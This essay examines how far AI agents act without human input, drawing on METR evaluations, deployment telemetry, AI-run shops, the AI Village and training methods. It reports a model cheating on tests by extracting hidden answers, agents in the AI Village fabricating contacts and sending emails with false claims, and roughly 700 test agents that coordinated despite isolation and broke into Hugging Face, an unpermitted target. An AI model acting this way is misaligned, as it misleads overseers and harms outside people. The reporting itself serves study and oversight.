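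METR published a newer set of results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

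### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to score its work. Its horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

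| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It believes from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

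The 11.3-hour value seems the most useful of these for someone who wants to delegate a job without supervising it, because a program that only passes the tests isn't what they asked for. That value may still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

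METR found the cheating partly because its reviewers read suspicious attempts. A customer who trusted the automatic tests would have missed it. A model can therefore look more successful than it is when no person checks its work, and the effect is largest on long tasks, which are the ones customers most want to avoid checking.

### What an 80% horizon means without a supervisor

A 50% success rate may be good enough if a person checks every result, but unsupervised work needs a higher rate. METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

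The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that makes this gap easier to interpret. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with time again counted in human minutes. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = h \times \log_2(1.25)$, or about $0.32h$. For Claude Opus 4.5, $h$ is 289 minutes, so the 80% horizon should be about 93 minutes. GPT-5 provides a second test, since METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, reports its 80% horizon as 25 minutes.

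| Model, on the original suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failures were constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both did worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts from their results on long ones. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, so this pair of models may be unusual.

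The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a person needs is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model will succeed, and it nearly always fails some fairly short tasks.

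This limits how much retrying helps. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of them. With the pattern METR found, and assuming an even chance on the mixed third, that figure would be only about 62.5%. A person or a reliable test would also have to identify the successful attempt.

Splitting a long job into short ones doesn't solve the problem either. Ten 27-minute tasks add up to about four and a half hours of human work. If Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 80% chance on each and never went back to fix a mistake, it would complete all ten only about 11% of the time. Yet on METR's curve it has roughly an even chance of completing a single four-and-a-half-hour task. Long tasks in the suite evidently differ from chains of unrelated short ones, since an agent can run its code, see an error and repair it, and its failures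 cluster in particular tasks. The 11% figure is a better guide to jobs where the agent gets no sign that it has gone wrong.

The 27-minute figure is rough. It falls near the end of the range where Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length, so a small change in the success rate there could move the 80% horizon by many minutes. Estimates at higher reliability are much less certain. Extending METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's model gives about four minutes, and neither is a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

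Newer models are much more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours on METR's chart. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of at least five hours if the chance of failure were constant throughout a task. Some of the gap therefore probably remains, though both values are too rough to estimate its size. Someone who assigned the model five four-hour tasks and didn't check the results should still expect one to be wrong.

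### From test tasks to paid work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and rarely require working with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The human times used to measure task length are also generous, because METR's contractors come to each task with little background, like a new hire. An employee who already knows the project might finish the same work much faster.

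The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's original brief and files, and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

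Manus, the best agent at the index's launch, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). On METR's curve, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies about a 21% chance of success on an 11.5-hour task. No agent in the index, including GPT-5, succeeded nearly that often.

Part of the reason is that many of the projects require skills in sound, video or three-dimensional design, which METR's suite mostly leaves out. The models of 2025 had trouble with images and sound even on short tests, so they might not have produced a good animation even with human help. These launch scores are also too old to show what the models of late 2026 would achieve.

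Some newer evidence also suggests a gap between tests and real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, even though two lead its general index of AI capabilities. One institute's work is a narrow sample, but the people who judged the results knew what they needed.

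Companies' internal records support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Naam calculates from company data that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He argues that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate these horizons by factors of 41 and 33 respectively.

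Naam's comparison is less damaging to METR's measurements than it sounds, because METR didn't measure the long horizons in it. They are extrapolated from a general capability index. Naam also notes that an expert in a field might be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so some of the gap comes from how each side counts human time. But a tenfold difference wouldn't account for all of it, and the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings about messy tasks. Horizons from tidy software tests are good evidence of fast progress, but they are poor estimates of how long a job someone can safely hand over to a model.

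All these trials measure how agents do alone, but none repeats the same tasks with a small amount of human help, which would be a very useful comparison. The agents would mostly lack information if one well-timed answer from a client doubled their success rate, and ability if it changed nothing. Feng and colleagues' proposal to find the least help an agent needs would separate these two cases.

### Agents with nothing to do

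In every trial so far, a person decided what the agent should achieve. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider gave the agents no task. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The instructions at the start of each cycle included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

Szeider's harness called the model again as soon as it finished and included the model's last output as a note to itself. The agent could store text in a memory that lasted between cycles, and it could message the human operator, who gave short answers and didn't normally start conversations. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

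The agents didn't produce random text or repeat themselves. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Built a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophized about its own nature | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
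| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **7** | |

One of the o3 runs began with how ants find food. Ants lay chemical trails that attract other ants, and computer scientists have copied this to find short routes through networks. The agent proposed adding "negative" trails that repel, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code in text and found four bugs. The run ended with a plan to fix them.

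In one run, a Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator about complex systems, but it started by reading its notes about itself. The agent then made the test easier by predicting only whether its next action would involve its memory or the operator.

In a Claude Opus run, the agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with all its planks replaced is still the same ship. It applied the puzzle to its own identity, then moved on to theories of consciousness. Near the end, it asked the operator about the "win condition" of their interaction. The operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite because he was mortal, and the agent wrote about the value of finite things for the rest of the run.

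### Whether the agents set their own goals

In a limited sense, the agents directed their own work. o3 chose ants as its subject without any suggestion from a person, then kept to one project for ten cycles, choosing each intermediate step. An agent told to fix a login bug also chooses its steps, but a person has given it the task. o3 sent the operator less than one message per run on average, so people had little chance to steer it.

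The other runs are weaker evidence because the operator contributed more. The agents sent about 79 messages across the experiment. When the Gemini agent asked what it was for, the operator said the purpose was to see what would emerge when it was free to investigate. The operator then approved the agent's definition of emergence and supplied examples. The Claude Opus agent moved from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged one of its arguments. The agents still chose their topics, but not entirely on their own.

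Szeider also told the agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that it existed in cycles and that it must choose what to explore. These instructions arguably set a task, though a very broad one, just as a teacher who tells a class to write about anything they like has still set an essay. They may also explain why so many runs dealt with the agent's own existence. They contained a good deal about the agent's unusual situation and nothing about the rest of the world, and the agent had no tools for looking at anything else.

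A better test would vary the wording of the instructions. Szeider used the same ones in all 18 runs, so the experiment can't show which behaviour came from the models and which from the prompt. The differences between models are more convincing, because every model received the same text. Szeider attributes these differences to training. OpenAI's models, for example, may have been trained so heavily to finish tasks that they invent one when they have none. If so, people still had a large influence on the choice of project, through training done months earlier.

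Even those differences are uncertain, because each model had only three runs. Szeider set the models to pick their tokens with little or no randomness, which would make repeated runs more alike. GPT-5's randomness was set to zero, so its three projects may be weaker evidence than three independent choices. But Grok 4 had the same setting and produced all three patterns, so the setting can't fully explain GPT-5's consistency.

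The agents' statements about themselves are poor evidence that they had desires of their own. Szeider asked the six models to rate each run on a ten-point scale from no experience to full human-level consciousness. The same run could get anything from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it. Szeider does not claim that the agents were conscious, and thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for what they wrote.

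The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes a similar pattern in conversations between two copies of the model with few or no instructions. Nearly all of them soon turned to consciousness and the models' own existence, and many ended in expressions of gratitude and spiritual language. Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly later version, also philosophized in all three of Szeider's runs. Finding the pattern in both set-ups makes it less likely that Szeider's prompt alone produced it, although two copies of one model will tend to reinforce each other's habits. Philosophizing looks more like a default topic than a project, since the conversations weren't working towards any result.

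Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. Omohundro's argument about subgoals predicts such behaviour from a capable system with an open-ended goal. The agents could have asked the operator for more time or tools, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence about these models. It is weak evidence about agents in general, because ten cycles is a short run and none of the projects would have gained much from extra resources. All six models also date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models.

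Choosing a project is much easier than choosing a good one. Szeider doesn't report whether o3's ant algorithm was new or useful. METR's November tests are more informative because METR gave models a broad aim and had people judge what the models chose to do with it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. It's hard to say how far behind people the models are without knowing how many human proposals would have passed. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. They have no comparable way to check quickly whether a research direction was worth choosing, so models' ability to choose good projects may improve more slowly than their ability to finish tasks chosen for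 them.

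## What records of deployed systems show about human involvement

Records of deployed systems show how much human involvement customers chose, whereas in controlled trials researchers decide how much help an agent gets. Customers may supervise an agent more closely than it needs or less closely than they should.

### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude-based agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) made by agents that thousands of customers had built. This sample covers many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same job. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but nearly all of the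 work is programming.

Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and why the work stopped. When they checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none, so the study's figures for human involvement are probably too high. The study could also miss some human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see.

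The basic measure for Claude Code is the turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, has a question or the user interrupts it. The agent that fixed the login bug would have done the job in one turn if it had no questions.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that the decline may have come from new users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude agents that run on a schedule without a person present.

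These turn lengths can't be compared with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take a skilled person. A turn measures how long the agent runs, so if it takes 20 minutes to finish a job that would take a person five hours, Anthropic records a 20-minute turn. Factors unrelated to the agent's ability, such as slow tests on the user's computer, can also lengthen a turn. The trend is difficult to interpret too, because a better model could shorten turns by working faster or lengthen them by leading users to try harder tasks.

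### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this is a shift from approving an agent's actions towards only observing them.

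Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. This seems right, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

The comparison doesn't show that experience makes people more trusting. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most people to trust an agent from the start.

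In the sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). A complex task can take hundreds of steps, and few people want to approve them all.

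Some agents worked with high autonomy on simple tasks. Anthropic had Claude rate the independence of each action from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for similar actions. Routine checks that a computer system was still running averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. These agents can run unattended because their jobs are so limited.

### What people still contribute during a task

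Anthropic also sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, and had Claude group the reasons for them. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
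| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about half of its stops (48%), Claude offered the user a choice or asked about a vague request. A more capable model might guess better what the user wants, but it can't look up a preference that the user hasn't expressed or even formed. In another third, Claude needed test results, diagnostic information or access. Users could prevent many of these stops by giving the same model more tools and permissions.

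The interruptions are better evidence of gaps in the model's knowledge or ability, since the largest group corrected the model or supplied missing context. But in at least 14% of all interruptions, people had what they needed or preferred to do the next part themselves.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these questions partly reflect the developer's choice. The study can't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. An agent that never asked would look more autonomous in these records but might do worse work.

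### Whether agents could handle more autonomy than they get

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps that new models would have caused if ability were the only factor. Another is that among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

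The smooth growth is decent evidence that trust and habit affect how long people let an agent run, but it doesn't show that agents would have succeeded if people had let them run longer. A simpler explanation for the staff figures is that the models improved. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, came out in November. Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

How much autonomy a model "can handle" depends on how many failures its user will accept. METR's original tests gave Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so a programmer who checked its work often wasn't necessarily being overcautious. Some users probably did supervise too much, especially those who approved harmless commands one at a time because that was the default setting, but the study doesn't show how many.

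The figures also predate the release of today's strongest models, and no developer appears to have published a comparable set since. OpenAI's October estimate of how often its agents finish research tasks alone covers only the company's own work, so it is weak evidence of what customers allow.

### Vending machines with an AI manager

Programming is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code and see whether it works. Running a business is messier. In a podcast episode, Wiblin (2026) discusses AI-run shops as some of the best available attempts to measure how much worse models do on messy work than on tidy tests.

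In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as letting an agent run a business "with no human input". People still supplied the goal. In the prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, they told the agent that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to make a profit from it.

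The agent lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost. Anthropic wrote in its report on that phase, *Project Vend*, that it "would not hire" the agent. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including one that always displayed what the shop had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to the follow-up report, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025).

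Some of this improvement came from rules that people wrote. Anthropic made the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them, and counts this among the most effective changes. The company also withheld access to a payment system, so that a person had to make every purchase.

Another AI agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to make the shopkeeper more disciplined, did less well as a supervisor. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic doubts that it helped profits. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Claude models had shown the same habit in conversations with little or no instruction, but these two agents had been assigned to run a business.

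People had to save the shop from mistakes several times. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing a future price for onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concludes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", and only part of it was physical work such as stacking shelves.

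Many of the customers were trying to trick the agent, which few shopkeepers have to deal with every day, so the failures exaggerate what would happen with honest customers. Still, Andon Labs had similar results across seven vending machines at several companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 but no meaningful profit at any machine, "despite regular intervention" by Andon Labs staff. One agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

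Andon Labs also checked whether the agents sought power. They tried to find new markets and customers, as their goal required, but none refused maintenance or resisted a shutdown. This agrees with Szeider's finding that agents without a task never tried to keep running. Neither result is strong evidence about more capable agents, especially ones with more to lose from a shutdown.

### A shop in San Francisco

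In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, called Andon Market, with an AI manager named Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It watches the premises through security cameras and communicates by email and phone. People still provided a great deal:

| Human input | What people supplied at Andon Market |
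|---|---|
| Setting the goal | An instruction to open a shop and make a profit |
| Help or approval during the task | Help with the lease and permits, reminders, legal checks and all the physical work |
| Data and feedback in training | The training of the Claude models that Luna runs on |
| Upkeep | $100,000 to spend, the premises, the software and the bill for computing |

It's unclear how many of Luna's everyday decisions people approve. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that most of the agent's dozens of daily decisions "happen without human input" and that it consults "the Board" when it gets stuck. But an SFGate reporter, whose article is excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that people have to rubber-stamp whatever Luna decides. A clerk described the work as "almost like I'm running the store", with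 an AI that has a checklist. A log of which decisions people approved, changed or started would settle the matter.

One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna's co-creator Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

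Luna's problem resembles the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. The policy was in Luna's saved notes, but notes don't help if the agent never looks at them. Luna was still lenient on a newer model. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

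Some oversight protected the employees. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

The shop has lost money. According to etailment, just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained after about five months. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. The full loss is probably well above $40,000, because Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500, which brings rent and AI to about $57,500. If the sales went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000 from it, which would leave only $2,500 for wages, stock and decoration.

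bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna had calculated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Actual sales averaged roughly $130 a day. Luna's pricing probably hurt sales, since it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. But a human manager with the same lease might have lost money too. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. Without a similar shop under a human manager, nobody can tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

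The AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that they would probably explode. Willison (2026) adds in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the staff put the manager's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

In another experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents choose the business themselves. Eight of the businesses listed on its page had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 between them. Some may have been very new, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would eventually do. The agents had more freedom than Luna because they picked the product, but people had still told them to make money.

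In September, Andon Labs offered its software to other companies under the name Pion. A customer sets a general direction and the agents work without constant supervision. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that the businesses already running on it were still losing money.

### The AI Village

The AI Village gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, then sets them open-ended goals. Its staff assigned 16 goals to 19 models between April and December 2025. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and gathered 23 people for an event in a park. At that stage, members of the public could join the chat and help. After the staff closed the chat to people, the agents still recruited 39 participants for an experiment and attracted 98 subscribers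 to a newsletter. The experiment had no control condition, so its results couldn't have shown much.

The staff repeated the charity goal in 2026 with better models and no people in the chat, and the agents raised $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the lower total mainly to a smaller human audience, since the people who followed the project in 2025 had also been its main donors. The agents also did most of their promotion on websites for other AI agents, which were unlikely to bring in donations.

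This is close to a comparison of the same task with and without human help, which the controlled trials lacked. But the people who helped in 2025 were often also the donors, and the novelty of an AI fundraiser had worn off, so the difference doesn't measure how much their advice was worth.

Even without people in the chat, the staff had to intervene. They stopped agents from misleading the experiment's participants about payment and ethics approval. They also found that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. Most of the email addresses didn't exist. OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts and the other agents treated it as real, which wasted more than eight hours of each agent's time. A person who asked to see the list might have prevented this.

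Tekofsky warns that the project shows what agents can do but doesn't measure how often they do it. Each model had only one copy with one set of memories, and weaker agents sometimes distracted stronger ones. Agents from late 2025 were also much more reliable than those from the spring, staying on task longer and making things up less often.

### Agents that went beyond their authorized task

The most serious departures from human instructions in 2026 happened during tests. In July, OpenAI was testing agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face was not a permitted target. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and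 files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together, but people had given them the evaluation. METR found that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, so the attack was a subgoal. The agents were still pursuing a task that OpenAI had set, but in a way OpenAI didn't want. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same when it cheated in METR's own tests, though the attack had far worse consequences for an outside company.

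Models from other developers, and in other tests, have behaved similarly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organizations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The UK's AI Security Institute then used a simulation, which couldn't harm real organizations, to measure how often models attack targets outside their task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the rates don't describe the public product, but they suggest that a more capable model isn't automatically better at staying within its instructions.

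These incidents are much stronger evidence for Omohundro's argument about subgoals than the earlier examples of models getting around obstacles in tests. They are still weak evidence that models choose their own final goals. An agent that broke into a company because it had decided to study that company, without any task that called for it, would be stronger evidence of that.

A milder example from the AI Village comes closer to this. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes neglected their assigned goals and worked on spreadsheets for weeks. They had mostly stopped pursuing the assigned task, rather than pursuing it too aggressively. But the spreadsheets look more like a habit from training than a project the models had reasons to prefer, and Tekofsky reports that the later GPT-5.2 didn't do this.

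Whether the attacker chose its own goal matters little to the company under attack, though it matters more for prevention. Clearer task limits and better isolation can reduce harmful subgoals, but a system that had abandoned its task might ignore those limits.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI for upkeep. They ran on its models, and OpenAI could cut them off once it knew what they were doing. According to OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

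## What people still supply when models are built

The agents in these shops, tests and attacks ran on models that people had spent months training. Users never see this kind of human input, and developers have automated parts of it. AI also does a growing share of the research behind the next model.

### The human part of each training stage

A chatbot can write a tenant's letter to a landlord about a broken boiler partly because its developers first trained it to predict an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. That text includes complaint letters, housing law and many discussions of boilers. Few of the people who wrote it were trying to help build a model. Developers now filter the text heavily and add text that other models have written, but they can't easily get much more text written by people.

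People then write good replies to prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and similar work when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The examples covered roughly 13,000 prompts, a tiny amount compared with the text from the first stage. A stronger model can write the examples instead, but the developers of the best models have no stronger model to copy, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues point out in *Absolute Zero* (2025).

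In the next stage, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate "reward model" learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If one letter to the landlord scores a point more than another, the reward model predicts that people would prefer it about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the LLM to write answers that score highly. A limited number of human comparisons can guide a huge amount of training, but the LLM also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if raters tended to choose longer letters, the LLM may pad its own.

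Models can do some of the comparing too. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of principles and had it judge which of two answers was less harmful. People still wrote the principles, and the model learned to be helpful from human ratings.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths question or programming task many times, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer or pass the tests. Nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning, but people usually still supply the questions and correct answers. Zhao and colleagues worry that producing enough good ones will become unsustainable as models improve. The tenant's letter doesn't fit this stage, because no program can check whether it is good.

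### Learning without human examples

Almost a decade ago, researchers trained a Go program without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned to predict strong human players' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random moves. It played against itself, searching ahead for good moves and recording who won each game. Its neural network then learned to predict the winner and the moves the search had favoured, which improved the next search.

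*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of removing human games. As a better test of that effect, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. Human examples had apparently limited how well the program could play.

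Go is an unusually favourable case. A computer can apply the rules perfectly, every game has a definite winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength.

Zhao and colleagues tried to get the same advantages for an LLM. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner invents programming problems and then solves them, with no human-written problems or answers. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, so that the input 3, 1, 2 gives the output 1, 3. The model may have to:

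- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that produces the output 1, 3 (3, 1, 9 would also work)
- write the program after seeing examples of inputs and outputs

Ordinary software runs the code, throws out problems that don't work and checks the answers. The same model earns rewards in both roles. As a solver, it gets 1 for a correct answer. As a problem-setter, its reward depends on $\bar{r}$, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

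$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem gets a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, 0.125 if it solves it in seven, and zero if it always or never solves it. (There are also penalties for badly formatted answers.) The formula gives the highest rewards to problems that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

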